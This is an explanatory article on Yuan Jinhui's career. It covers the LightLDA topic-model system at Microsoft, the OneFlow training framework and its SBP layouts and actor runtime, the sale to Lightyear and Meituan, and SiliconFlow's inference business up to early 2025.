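# Yuan Jinhui's career: Tsinghua, Microsoft Research Asia, OneFlow and SiliconFlow

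## Education and large-scale machine learning at Microsoft, up to 2016

Yuan Jinhui (袁进辉) is a Chinese computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on software that distributes large machine-learning jobs across many computers. At Microsoft he led development of LightLDA, a system that sorts the words of more than a billion web pages into topics. In 2017 he founded OneFlow, which wrote software for training neural networks, and in 2023 he founded SiliconFlow, which runs other developers' AI models for paying users. He is SiliconFlow's chairman and chief executive.

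### Basic terms

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. If a program estimates the price of a flat by multiplying the floor area by some figure, that figure is the model's only parameter. Training means setting the parameters by running the model over data. In this example, the program goes through thousands of past sales and adjusts the figure until its estimates are close to the prices buyers paid. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when somebody enters 80 square metres and gets back a price. Models that work on text take it in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program might split "unhappily" into the tokens "un", "happi" and "ly". In LightLDA, each occurrence of a whole word is one token.

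When a training job is too large for one computer, engineers divide it in two main ways. In data parallelism, each machine has a copy of the model and a different share of the data. If ten machines split ten million documents, each would process a million, and they would periodically combine their updates to the model. Model parallelism splits the model itself. If the parameters take up 400 gigabytes and each machine has room for 100, four machines can hold a quarter each.

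### From Xidian to Microsoft

Yuan received a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology from Xidian University in July 2003 and a doctorate in the same subject from Tsinghua University in July 2008. These dates come from the directors' biographies in SiliconFlow's draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filings site. His doctoral supervisor was Zhang Bo, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a founding figure of AI research in China, according to Chinese press reports by 智东西 (*中国最大独立Token工厂，启动港股IPO*, 2026) and 创投日报 (*AI Token工厂第一股要来了*, 2026).

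Yuan's early papers are about video. *Tsinghua University at TRECVID 2004* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2004) covers two tasks from TRECVID, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which research groups test their programs for searching and indexing video against one another. The tasks were shot boundary detection, which means finding the points where one camera shot gives way to the next, and recognizing what a shot contains. Yuan was the first of eleven authors and Zhang the last. Yuan was still publishing on shot boundaries in 2007, and *THU and ICRC at TRECVID 2008* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2008) lists him with Zhang in Tsinghua's intelligent multimedia group.

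Video analysis is therefore a plausible subject for his thesis, but the biography on HKEXnews doesn't give the title. It also lists no post or project, in computational neuroscience or any other field, for the almost five years between his doctorate in July 2008 and his start at Microsoft in June 2013. Yuan later said that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, had also invited him in 2013 to join its young news app, Toutiao. He chose Microsoft, where he became a lead researcher.

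### How LightLDA works

A topic model is a statistical model that treats each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a distribution over words. An article on a football club's debts might be 60 per cent one topic, in which "match" and "goal" are frequent, and 40 per cent another, in which "loan" and "shares" are. The program infers the topics from the words that appear together. Internet companies used topic models, mainly the standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in advertising and recommendation, and trained the largest on clusters of up to thousands of machines. In *LightLDA*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2014) set out to train a much larger model on as few as eight machines. They wanted a million topics because a model with only a few thousand misses the many small, specialised subjects on the web.

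Training starts by giving every token a provisional topic. The program then goes through the collection again and again and reconsiders one token at a time. In ordinary Gibbs sampling, the method from which LightLDA departs, it draws the token's new topic at random, and the probability of topic *k* is proportional to

(Dₖ + α) × (Wₖ + β) / (Nₖ + Vβ)

Dₖ is the number of other tokens in the same document that currently have topic *k*. Wₖ is the number of other occurrences of the same word in the whole collection with that topic, and Nₖ is the number of all other tokens in the collection with that topic. V is the size of the vocabulary, and α and β are small constants that keep every topic's probability above zero. The first factor is larger for topics that are common in the document, and the rest of the formula is larger for topics in which the word is common.

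Gibbs sampling computes this value for all K topics before it draws one, so a single pass over 200 billion tokens with a million topics would need 2 × 10¹⁷ such calculations. Two earlier methods had reduced the work by taking advantage of most counts being zero. SparseLDA's time per token grows with the number of topics present in the document plus the number of topics in which the word occurs. AliasLDA removes the dependence on the second number by preparing some of the probabilities in advance, but it still slows down on long documents, such as web pages, that contain many topics.

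LightLDA's time per token does not grow with the number of topics at all. It relies on the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a general technique for sampling from a distribution that is expensive to compute in full. The program draws a candidate topic *t* from some cheaper distribution *q*, called the proposal, and compares it with the token's current topic *s*. If *p* is the Gibbs formula above, the token switches to *t* with probability

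min(1, p(t)q(s) / p(s)q(t))

and otherwise keeps *s*. Only two topics enter the calculation, whatever the size of K. The art lies in choosing *q*. A proposal that picks uniformly among a million topics costs almost nothing, but nearly all its candidates would be poor ones and the sampler would hardly move. If *q* were the same as *p*, the token would accept every candidate, at the full price of Gibbs sampling.

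Yuan and colleagues split the Gibbs formula into its two factors and use each as a proposal in turn. The document proposal follows the first factor and takes almost no computation to draw from. Suppose a document has five tokens, with the topics 3, 3, 7, 3 and 9. The program picks one of the five tokens at random and copies its topic, so it proposes topic 3 with probability 3/5 and topics 7 and 9 with probability 1/5 each, matching their frequencies in the document. It doesn't need to count topics or build a table, because the list of assignments already serves as one. To account for the constant α, the program occasionally draws from all K topics instead, so that a topic absent from the document can still enter it.

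Suppose the program is updating the first token, which has topic 3, and draws topic 7, which fits the word a tenth as well. Two other tokens in the document have topic 3 and one has topic 7, so, leaving out the small constants, the true odds of 7 against 3 are 1/10 × 1/2, or 0.05. The draw was three times as likely to produce topic 3 as topic 7, so the rule multiplies the odds by three to compensate. The token therefore changes to topic 7 with probability 0.15.

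The word proposal follows the second factor and favours topics in which the word is common across the whole collection. LightLDA draws from it using an alias table, a standard device that rearranges unequal probabilities into bins of equal size, with at most two topics in each. The program picks a bin uniformly and then one of the topics in it, again in constant time. Building the table takes longer, but the program reuses each table for many tokens, which spreads the building time across them. A word's own table covers only the topics in which that word currently occurs, and all words share a second table for the remainder.

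Either proposal alone would eventually reach the right distribution. With only a few steps per token, however, the word proposal concentrates each word in a few topics but spreads each document over many, and the document proposal does the opposite. Yuan and colleagues tested this on *New York Times* articles with 1,000 topics. Alternating the two proposals gave compact descriptions of both words and documents, nearly as good as those from SparseLDA, which samples from the exact formula.

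Even with a fast sampler, the model is far too big for one machine's memory. It is a table of counts with a row for each word and a column for each topic, and the team found that processing a few million documents involves almost all of it. A machine that worked through its documents one at a time would constantly be fetching rows over the network. In LightLDA, each machine instead keeps its share of the documents on its own disk and loads one block of them into memory. It then fetches the rows for a limited set of words, called a model slice, and resamples only the tokens of those words throughout the block before fetching the next slice.

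The machines never send documents over the network, because the documents take up more space than the model. Each machine works through the table in slices, loading the next slice while it is still sampling with the current one. This combines data parallelism, because the documents are divided among the machines, with model parallelism, because no machine has to hold the whole table at once.

LightLDA's machines exchange counts through a parameter server, a store spread over the memory of all the machines, which any of them can read and update. The parameter server came from Petuum, an open-source system for distributed machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University. Petuum also lets a machine carry on with slightly outdated counts instead of waiting for the slowest machine, and the team allowed a lag of one round. Four of the paper's nine authors, Wei Dai, Jinliang Wei, Xun Zheng and Eric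 Xing, were at Carnegie Mellon, and Qirong Ho was at the Institute for Infocomm Research in Singapore. Yuan's co-authors at Microsoft were Tie-Yan Liu, Wei-Ying Ma and Fei Gao, who was also at Beihang University.

The table's size was still a problem. With a million words, a million topics and four bytes per count, it would take up 4 terabytes. Hash tables, which store only the nonzero counts, would shrink it, but in the team's trials they made sampling several times slower. In the team's web pages, 10 per cent of the vocabulary accounts for almost 95 per cent of the tokens, so LightLDA keeps the rows for these frequent words as full arrays, which are quick to read, and puts the rare words in hash tables. This reduced the model to 0.7 terabytes, or about 30 gigabytes per machine on 24 machines.

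### Results and the "trillion-parameter" model

In their largest experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 1 million topics and a vocabulary of 1 million words on 1.2 billion web pages from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which contained about 200 billion tokens. They give the time as 180 hours on 8 machines and 60 hours on 24. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the model converged, meaning that its fit to the text stopped improving, within 5 days on 8 machines and 2 days on 24. They don't explain the difference. By either account, the job took days on a cluster that a university department could afford.

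The system made better use of extra machines later in training. In a separate test with a smaller vocabulary of 50,000 words, throughput scaled poorly over the first ten passes because the table was still full of non-zero counts and the traffic saturated the cluster's network. Once the words had settled into fewer topics, scaling was close to perfect.

The team also compared LightLDA with two rival samplers, SparseLDA and AliasLDA, in a smaller, better-controlled test. They ran all three on a single processor thread, with 1,000 or 10,000 topics, on about 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 8.2 million documents from the medical database PubMed. LightLDA was around three to five times as fast as AliasLDA, which was consistently faster than SparseLDA. SparseLDA made the most progress with each pass over the data, as expected of a method that samples exactly, but LightLDA was fastest overall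 because its passes were much shorter.

The claims about whole systems have weaker support. Yuan and colleagues reported that LightLDA processed 50 million documents an hour on a 20-core machine, against roughly 2 million on an 8-core machine for YahooLDA, an earlier system, or about ten times as many per core. But they took the YahooLDA figure from published reports and did not run both systems on the same data and hardware. The experiments therefore do not establish that LightLDA was "the world's fastest" system of its kind at the time, as SiliconFlow describes it on HKEXnews. They do establish that its sampler was faster, and that it trained a model about a hundred times larger than those in earlier publications on far fewer machines.

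The paper's count of a trillion parameters is correct in the sense that one million words times one million topics makes a trillion cells, but most of those cells are empty. Each token adds one to a single cell, so 200 billion tokens could fill at most a fifth of the table, and after 100 passes only 2 billion cells, or 0.2 per cent, were nonzero. The figure is also not comparable to the parameter count of a neural network. An ordinary dense network uses every parameter to process every token, whereas LightLDA reads a handful of cells for each token, and each cell is only a tally of past assignments. A trillion-parameter language model therefore takes vastly more computation to train.

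It is also unclear how useful the million topics were. The team measured fit by likelihood, which is how probable the model makes the text it was trained on. As evidence of practical value, they cited earlier research in which large topic models improved the prediction of advertising clicks, but they did not run such a test on the Bing model.

LightLDA came just before neural networks took over most work on text, and it remains of interest as engineering. Microsoft made the code public in November 2015 as part of its open-source Distributed Machine Learning Toolkit. Yuan left the company in October 2016, according to his biography on HKEXnews. 智东西 also reports that he left in 2016 to start a business, while 创投日报 gives 2017, the year he founded OneFlow.

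## OneFlow: a new framework for training large models, 2017–2022

Yuan left Microsoft because he expected neural networks to outgrow the software used to train them. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, most of which multiply it by a table of parameters and then apply a simple function. Programmers write and train networks in a deep learning framework, which organizes the calculations and runs them on graphics processors (GPUs). The frameworks that came to dominate the field, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, worked well for models that fitted on one GPU. For bigger jobs, they offered only data parallelism.

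That approach becomes less practical as models grow. *OneFlow* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes data parallelism as best suited to models with fewer than tens of millions of parameters. A larger model may not fit in a single GPU's memory, and the GPUs spend too long exchanging updates, because every training step produces one for each parameter. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. By then other developers had written add-ons that split large models across GPUs, but each served a particular kind of model, such as language models or face recognition, and they did not work together. Yuan wanted a single framework, written from scratch, that could divide any network in any way.

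He founded OneFlow in Beijing in January 2017. *兼容PyTorch,25倍加速,国产!* (2022), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, dates the start of the project to the end of 2016, which supports the earlier of the two dates given for his departure from Microsoft. His early backers included the investment firm Hillhouse, the video app company Kuaishou and one of its co-founders, Su Hua.

OneFlow open-sourced its framework, also called OneFlow, in July 2020. By 2021 the company had grown from three people to more than 50. That year Yuan told the South China Morning Post (*How one man’s dream to rival Google’s AI chief reflects China’s quest*) that he believed it was only a matter of time before the framework rivalled TensorFlow and PyTorch. He also hoped to become China's counterpart to Jeff Dean, who then headed Google's AI research.

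### SBP: describing how to divide a table

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Take

X = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

where each inner bracket is a row. X might be the data, with one example per row, and W a layer's parameters. To get the top-left number of the product XW, multiply the first row of X by the first column of W, number by number, and add the results: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The other three work the same way, and the product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

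SBP, the notation at the centre of OneFlow, describes how a table is spread over several devices. The letters stand for split, broadcast and partial-value. If a table is split, each device has some of its rows or columns. If it is broadcast, each device has a full copy. If it is partial-value, each device has a full-size table of incomplete numbers, and combining these tables entry by entry, usually by adding them, gives the true table.

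Two devices can share the multiplication above in several ways. In data parallelism, X is split by row and W is broadcast, so each device has different examples and all the parameters. One device multiplies [1, 2] by W and gets [19, 22], the top row of the answer, while the other gets [43, 50]. In model parallelism, both devices have all of X and each has one column of W, so each produces one column of the answer.

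The partial-value state appears when X is split by column and W by row. The first device has the column 1, 3 from X and the row 5, 6 from W, and multiplying them gives [[5, 6], [15, 18]]. The second has the column 2, 4 and the row 7, 8, which give [[14, 16], [28, 32]]. Each table contains only part of the value of every entry in the answer, so the two must be added to get [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

Yuan and his team wrote rules of this kind for every operation in the framework, so that once the layout of the inputs is known, the layout of the output follows. For matrix multiplication there are six:

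| Layout of X | Layout of W | Layout of XW |
|---|---|---|
| Split by row | Broadcast | Split by row |
| Broadcast | Split by column | Split by column |
| Split by column | Split by row | Partial |
| Partial | Broadcast | Partial |
| Broadcast | Partial | Partial |
| Broadcast | Broadcast | Broadcast |

The fourth rule is useful because it lets the devices put off communicating. Suppose the next step multiplies the result by a third table, V, which is a single column containing 1 and 1. Both devices have a copy of V. If they first exchanged their partial tables and added them up, each would send four numbers, eight in all. But they can also multiply their partial tables by V straight away. The first device gets 11 and 33, the second gets 30 and 60, and the sums are 41 and 93, the same as the full table would have given. Each device then has only two numbers to send, four in all.

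Delaying the addition doesn't always help. If V had more columns than rows, the result would be larger than the table before it, so adding first would mean exchanging less data. The devices also have to add their results before many of the simple functions that networks apply between multiplications. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero. If two devices have 5 and −3, the sum is 2, and the function leaves it unchanged. But if each device applies the function to its own number first, the sum is 5. The notation makes it possible to delay the exchange where the arithmetic permits, and to choose the point where it moves the least data.

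A OneFlow user writes the network much as they would for a single GPU, then specifies which devices each part should run on and how to lay out certain tables. The compiler, which turns this description into an execution plan, applies the rules to the remaining tables. Sometimes one operation produces a table in a layout that the next can't use. If the first leaves its result split by row and the next needs a full copy on every device, the compiler inserts a communication step in which the devices send one another their rows. For a partial table, it inserts a step that adds up the versions. Going from a full copy to a split table needs no traffic, because every device already has the part it will keep.

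The layouts could also be nested. For example, a user could split a table between machines and copy each machine's part to all of its GPUs, which combines data and model parallelism. Yuan and colleagues left automatic selection for later work, so users still had to choose a good layout themselves.

### The actor runtime

The runtime carries out the compiler's plan, and its main difficulty is memory. Suppose a GPU has 6 gigabytes free and two operations have received their data, one needing 8 gigabytes and the other 5. In the frameworks that Yuan and colleagues criticized, an operation counted as ready once its inputs were available, so the scheduler might pick the larger one first. The program would then either crash for lack of memory or wait. If it waited, it could deadlock by holding up the smaller operation, which would have fitted and might have released the memory that the larger one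 needed.

OneFlow wraps each operation in a small program called an actor. Each actor has a fixed number of memory buffers for its output, set aside before training starts. It runs its operation only when its inputs have arrived and one of its buffers is free. When it finishes, it sends a message to the actors that use the result. Once they have all read the result and sent a message back, the buffer is free again. Because an operation never starts without a free buffer for its output, the situation in the example cannot arise.

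The same rule lets successive stages overlap. For example, one actor may load images from disk into two buffers while another trains on them. The loader fills the second buffer while the trainer works on the first, then pauses until the first is free again. The GPU therefore rarely waits for data, and a fast loader can't fill up the memory when the trainer falls behind. In the team's data-loading test, OneFlow ran almost as fast with real images as with artificial ones generated in memory, which need no loading. TensorFlow and PyTorch needed an Nvidia plug-in to load data efficiently.

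Both parts of this mechanism had precedents. Computer scientists had described actors in 1973, and Yuan and colleagues point out that their buffer rule is equivalent to a method for controlling traffic in telecommunications networks. They applied the mechanism to everything in a training job, including moving data between machines, which other frameworks handled separately from the calculations. The actor runtime took about 3,000 lines of code, compared with 20,000 for the compiler.

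### The 2021 tests

Yuan and colleagues tested OneFlow on four machines with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs each. The largest models of the time needed far more hardware. Training GPT-3, for example, would have taken about seven months on 512 V100s.

The biggest gains came in data parallelism, which the rival frameworks already supported. On ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, OneFlow processed 23 to 31 per cent more data per second than the official versions of the TensorFlow, PyTorch and MXNet frameworks with 32-bit numbers (FP32), and 71 to 213 per cent more with 16-bit numbers (FP16). Nvidia also distributes versions of these frameworks tuned for its GPUs, and OneFlow's lead over those was smaller, at 9 to 30 per cent in FP32 and 8 to 47 per cent in FP16. On BERT, a language model, OneFlow beat the tuned versions by 9 to 47 per cent in FP32 and by about 55 per cent in FP16.

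It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new design. OneFlow's developers ran all the tests themselves, and they had put a lot of work into making each model run at least as fast on a single GPU as it did in other frameworks, so that they could compare how well the frameworks scaled from a similar starting point. But even a small lead on one GPU carries over to 32 GPUs.

The comparison with Megatron-LM separates the two effects better. Megatron-LM, a PyTorch-based library for training large language models, can combine data and model parallelism. OneFlow trained the language model GPT-2 faster in several configurations, although the two systems' execution plans were essentially the same. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to kernel fusion, merging several small GPU operations into one so that the GPU doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them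 back. OneFlow fused more operations and was faster even on one GPU. This is useful engineering, but it has little to do with SBP or actors, and Megatron-LM's developers could have done the same.

SBP's advantage was that it saved programmers work. The developers of InsightFace, a face-recognition system, had divided their model across GPUs by hand. OneFlow's compiler produced essentially the same plan after the user specified the layout of a few tables, and OneFlow's version ran slightly faster. Yuan and colleagues also reproduced ZeRO, a Microsoft technique that saves memory by dividing the optimizer's data, such as running averages of past updates, among the GPUs instead of storing a full copy on each. Their version took about 300 lines of code, compared with about 2,000 for the original, and it used less memory and ran faster. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings because it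 leaves out the compiler that made the short version possible. Still, a user who wanted to try a new way of dividing a model would have had much less code to write.

### Influence on PyTorch

Supporters of OneFlow have claimed that the mainstream frameworks followed its design. Written evidence partly supports this claim for PyTorch. PyTorch's request for comments (RFC) on a new feature called DTensor describes it as "mainly inspired by" OneFlow, Google's GSPMD and a TensorFlow feature also called DTensor. The name is short for "distributed tensor", and a tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. PyTorch repeated the credit in its release notes for version 2.6 and linked to the 2021 paper.

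The three layouts in PyTorch's documentation, Shard, Replicate and Partial, correspond closely to OneFlow's split, broadcast and partial-value. Partial is the most likely to have been borrowed directly, because the request for comments names partial sums as the feature that distinguishes OneFlow's layouts from GSPMD's. The idea has since spread to software built on DTensor. *DTensor (Distributed Tensor)*, a guide from ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine, multiplies a table split by column by one split by row, gets a partial result and then adds it up across the devices, as in the example above.

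The origin of split and broadcast is less certain. Google researchers introduced the same two layouts, but not OneFlow's partial state, in GShard, published in 2020. PyTorch's developers call OneFlow's approach a variant of GSPMD, Google's later system, but Yuan and his colleagues say that they and the GShard team developed the idea independently, and they cite OneFlow's public commit history as proof.

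PyTorch's credit also covers only the layouts, not the actor runtime, and DTensor began without a compiler like OneFlow's. PyTorch's developers warned that DTensor could be slower than their existing tools for data parallelism because it handled one operation at a time and could not plan communication across the whole network. They were exploring a compiler to fix this. Speed was still a concern in 2026, when Runway's engineering post *Why Distributed Training Is Hard* warned that DTensor can slow training at scale unless engineers design around it.

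Researchers also used SBP to automate the choice of layout, which OneFlow had left to its users. *AutoDDL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that estimates how much communication each possible layout would need and searches, layer by layer, for a combination that needs little. The search takes a few minutes on a laptop. Partial sums gave the program more options than GShard would have, because GShard adds up such results immediately. For one layer of a large language model on 64 machines, the program found a plan that exchanged 8 gigabytes of data, compared with 15 for the best Megatron-LM plan. Total training time fell by up to 31.1 per cent on a Swiss supercomputer and by up to 10 per cent on Google's cloud. These results are good evidence that the partial state was useful, but they are not independent, since Yuan and his OneFlow colleague Ran Guo were among the paper's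 five authors.

### Why the business failed

OneFlow built its framework for very large training jobs but found few people who ran them. The company had no commercial income in its first four years, and it cut pay and laid off staff. By late 2022 it was still working with at most a few hundred GPUs.

It had also been hard to adopt. When OneFlow released the code in 2020, a user had to define the whole network before running any of it, so that the compiler could plan ahead. Researchers preferred PyTorch, which ran each line as it came and so made mistakes much easier to find. The team spent more than a year adding the same way of working to OneFlow. By version 0.7, in 2022, users could move common models over from PyTorch by changing one line, according to 机器之心. Switching was now easier, but OneFlow worked much more like PyTorch and had to compete with a free product that users already knew.

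The larger problem was that the industry settled on one kind of network, the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and BERT. Yuan had been right that models would outgrow a single GPU, but he had prepared for many different large models, each needing its own way of dividing the work. Once specialists had worked out by hand how to split a Transformer, everyone else could reuse their code, and a general solution lost much of its value. Yuan later said the whole effort had been like "performance art". The team's own comparison with Megatron-LM had already pointed to the problem, since that specialized library used essentially the same plan as OneFlow.

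## The sale to Lightyear and the founding of SiliconFlow, 2023–2024

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wang Huiwen publicly called for AI researchers to join him in a new company, Lightyear (光年之外), which was to build a Chinese version of ChatGPT. Wang had co-founded the food-delivery company Meituan and stepped down as its vice president in 2020. He invested $50 million in Lightyear at a valuation of $200 million, according to *China’s Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s AI Startup for USD285 Million* (Lu and Lv, 2023).

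Wang needed engineers, and OneFlow had a team that had spent six years on software for training large models. The company also had almost no money left, with net assets of less than 600,000 yuan at the end of 2022 after a loss of 19.2 million yuan that year.

### From share swap to takeover

The first talks between the two companies failed, but a second attempt succeeded. On 28 March, Caixin's *Meituan Co-Founder's AI Startup to Buy OneFlow Technology* (2023) reported that OneFlow's board had approved a share swap, in which the buyer pays with its own shares instead of cash. Lightyear completed the purchase in April, according to Meituan's *Connected Transactions* (2023), an announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Sources disagree about the month because some, such as TechNode's *Meituan purchases co-founder's AI firm Light Year* (2023), give late March, when the deal became public.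 Yuan became a co-founder of Lightyear.

Lightyear gained control of OneFlow, though it owned 46.52 per cent of the shares at the end of June. Yuan held 34.63 per cent, and a partnership he almost entirely owned held the other 18.84 per cent. OneFlow's earlier backers, such as Hillhouse and Kuaishou, no longer held shares in it directly.

In May, Lightyear raised money from outside investors. The investment firm HongShan paid $28 million for 2.44 per cent of the shares, which implies a company value of about $1.15 billion, nearly six times Wang's figure in February. Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, invested another $5 million through a holding company.

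Wang Huiwen then fell ill and went on medical leave. He resigned from Meituan's board for health reasons with effect from 26 June, as Finet (2023) reported, and on 29 June Meituan agreed to buy Lightyear. Meituan set out a price in three parts:

- $233.7 million in cash for the shares in Lightyear's offshore parent company
- 366.9 million yuan, or about $50 million, to repay bonds that Lightyear's Chinese company had issued
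- one yuan to Wang Huiwen for his shares in the Chinese company

Wang's holding company owned almost 77 per cent of the offshore parent and received nothing for it. HongShan and Wang Xing got back exactly what they had paid. Lightyear still had about $285 million in net cash, roughly the same as the total price, so Meituan in effect refunded the investors with Lightyear's own money and paid next to nothing for the company's technology and staff of about 70.

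Meituan acquired OneFlow only indirectly, because Lightyear's Chinese company held the controlling stake. Some accounts of Yuan's career leave out Lightyear. Bamboo Works' *SiliconFlow does AI integration*, for instance, describes Meituan as the buyer.

### A new company for the old team

Meituan intended to continue Lightyear's work on language models, but Yuan left to start another company. He later explained that rivals were recruiting his engineers and that he thought only a new company could keep the team together.

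SiliconFlow's ownership fits that explanation. Yuan founded the company on 29 August 2023 with registered capital of one million yuan, all of it his own. On 28 December he transferred 60 per cent of his stake to three entities, according to SiliconFlow's *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of its draft prospectus. 创投日报 identifies them as vehicles for giving employees a stake.

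The separation from OneFlow was gradual. Liu Juncheng, an engineer at OneFlow since 2018, became SiliconFlow's chief technology officer, and Zhao Zhen, OneFlow's chief operating officer, took the same role at SiliconFlow. According to the biographies on HKEXnews, both at first worked full-time at SiliconFlow under staffing assignment agreements, in which one employer lends staff to another. The biographies also list Yuan at OneFlow until December 2023, four months after he founded SiliconFlow. Relations with Meituan seem to have stayed good, since the subsidiary that bought Lightyear's Chinese company agreed to invest in SiliconFlow in January 2025.

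SiliconFlow signed its first funding round, an angel round, on the day of the share transfers. It raised 47.2 million yuan at a valuation of 280 million yuan, including the new money. The investors were Sinovation Ventures, Glory Ventures, Miracle Plus and two individuals, Tang Yuyu and Wang Huiwen.

Wang paid 5 million yuan for shares at the same price as the other investors. He also bought a larger number at face value for 30,499 yuan. Those shares would have cost about 6.9 million yuan at the price of the round, and SiliconFlow does not explain the discount. Together, the two purchases gave him about 4.2 per cent of the company.

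### From training to inference

Yuan had learned at OneFlow that only a few organizations train large models. Many more want to use them, and every request requires inference. Developers had also begun to publish the parameters of capable models, so a company could run them for paying customers without the expense of training its own. Much of the team's experience with training applied to inference, because a large model still has to be divided among GPUs, and merging small GPU operations speeds up both.

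An inference service handles a request in two stages. First it processes the prompt, whose tokens are all known from the start, so the GPU can work on many of them at once. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If the answer begins "The capital of", the model has to process "of" before it can choose the next word.

The second stage would be wasteful if the model reprocessed the whole text for every token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it would process 1,009 tokens to produce the tenth token of the answer. Inference software avoids this by storing intermediate results for each token in what engineers call the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). The model then processes only the newest token and looks up the stored results for the rest.

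Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* explains that the GPU's calculation speed usually limits the first stage, while its memory speed limits the second. To generate a token, the GPU has to read from memory the parameters the model uses, but it does relatively little arithmetic with each one. Cloudflare, which runs its own inference service, therefore assigns the two stages to separate servers.

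It also stores the parameters differently on each. Four-bit numbers take up half as much space as eight-bit ones, so the GPU can read them faster, which helps it generate tokens. But it has to expand them before calculating with them, which slows down the first stage. With GLM, a Chinese open model, the service processed about 10,160 prompt tokens a second using eight-bit numbers and 8,660 using four-bit ones, according to Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*.

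### Why batching lowers the cost

Generating text for one user leaves most of a GPU's computing power idle. Batching reduces this idle capacity. The GPU reads the model's parameters once and uses them to produce the next token for many users at the same time.

Suppose a GPU rents for 18 yuan an hour and takes 40 milliseconds to generate a token for a single user. That speed is realistic, because vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) reports about the same time per token for a large model on a cluster of 24 GPUs before tuning. The GPU in the example produces 25 tokens a second, or 90,000 an hour, so a million tokens cost 200 yuan.

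Now suppose 20 people use it at once. Each step takes a little longer, say 50 milliseconds, but produces 20 tokens instead of one. The GPU then generates 400 tokens a second, or 1.44 million an hour, and the cost falls to 12.50 yuan per million tokens. Each user gets 20 tokens a second, slightly fewer than before.

The saving depends on having enough users. If only two people are online at night and each step takes 40 milliseconds, the cost rises to 100 yuan per million tokens. The main economic argument for a business like SiliconFlow is that a service with thousands of customers can keep its batches full more easily than a company that runs a model just for its own staff.

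Memory limits the size of a batch, because every conversation needs its own cache. If the GPU has 80 gigabytes and the model takes up 60, there is room for 20 conversations of one gigabyte each. But the length of an answer is not known in advance. If the software reserved four gigabytes for each conversation to be safe, only five would fit, and most of the reserved space would stay empty.

Red Hat's *How AI inference works* describes PagedAttention, which divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them as a conversation grows. OneFlow's actors instead set aside fixed buffers before training began. This suited training because the size of each table, unlike the length of a conversation, is usually known beforehand.

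Answers also finish at different times. If a batch contains one answer of 1,000 tokens and 19 of 100, the GPU spends most of its time serving a single user. Continuous batching gives each free place to a waiting request as soon as an answer ends. Cloudflare reports that, in its own service, these techniques together allow hundreds of requests to share one GPU's memory.

### Products and customers in 2024

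SiliconFlow had three main products by the end of 2024. The first was an inference engine, the software that carries out the steps above. The second was a library that speeds up image and video generation. Image generators typically start with random noise and refine it in a series of passes, so saving a little time on each pass adds up. The third was a cloud platform where developers could use open models and pay by the token.

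The company opened the token service in May 2024. That month the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its open model DeepSeek-V2, and SiliconFlow hosted it on Nvidia's H100 chips. SiliconFlow later moved its DeepSeek service to Huawei's Ascend chips because of cost. Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025) links the change to V2's successors, V3 and R1, so V2 may never have run on Ascend.

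Huawei had by then become an investor through its investment arm, Hubble, which joined SiliconFlow's second funding round. The AI developer Zhipu and the internet security company Qihoo 360 also took part. SiliconFlow signed the first agreement for the round in May 2024 and further agreements in January 2025, when Meituan joined. Pandaily's *Chinese AI Startup SiliconFlow Secures Nearly ¥100 Million in Funding* overstates the amount, which SiliconFlow gives as 65.8 million yuan.

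Yuan also hired people with experience selling to businesses, which the founding team largely lacked. Zeng Hua, who had worked at Microsoft, Baidu and JD.com, joined in June to run the commercial side. A month later Hu Jian, a former Microsoft Research Asia researcher who had since run start-ups, took charge of installations on customers' own premises. SiliconFlow counts both as co-founders, although they joined almost a year after it began.

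Those installations brought in most of the money. SiliconFlow's *Application Proof*, the full draft of its prospectus, reports revenue of 7.35 million yuan for 2024, compared with 6,000 yuan in the last four months of 2023:

| Source of revenue, 2024 | Customers | Revenue (yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installations on customers' premises | 28 | 6.28 million | 85.4% |
| Reserved computing capacity in the cloud | 7 | 614,000 | 8.4% |
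| Token service | 2,455 | 455,000 | 6.2% |

SiliconFlow installed its software in customers' own data centres and charged for a licence and the work involved. These contracts appealed to large companies that already owned chips or wanted to keep their data in-house. They were worth about 224,000 yuan per customer, while the average paying customer of the token service spent about 185 yuan.

According to 创投日报, the company spent 64.5 million yuan on research and development in 2024, almost nine times its revenue, and lost 81.9 million yuan overall. Its revenue did cover the direct cost of providing its services, with a gross margin of 39.4 per cent.

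The token service had many users but hardly any income. Of the 57,431 people who used it in 2024, about 4 per cent paid. In December the cloud platform processed an average of 47.8 billion tokens a day. Even if SiliconFlow had earned all of the year's cloud revenue in that month, it would have made only about 0.72 yuan per million tokens, so much of the use must have been free or very cheap.

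## SiliconFlow from the DeepSeek boom to a Hong Kong listing application, 2025–2026

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the one SiliconFlow had started with. Yuan said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had advised him to prepare at least 20 Nvidia H800 servers to run it, and ideally 80. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export limits.

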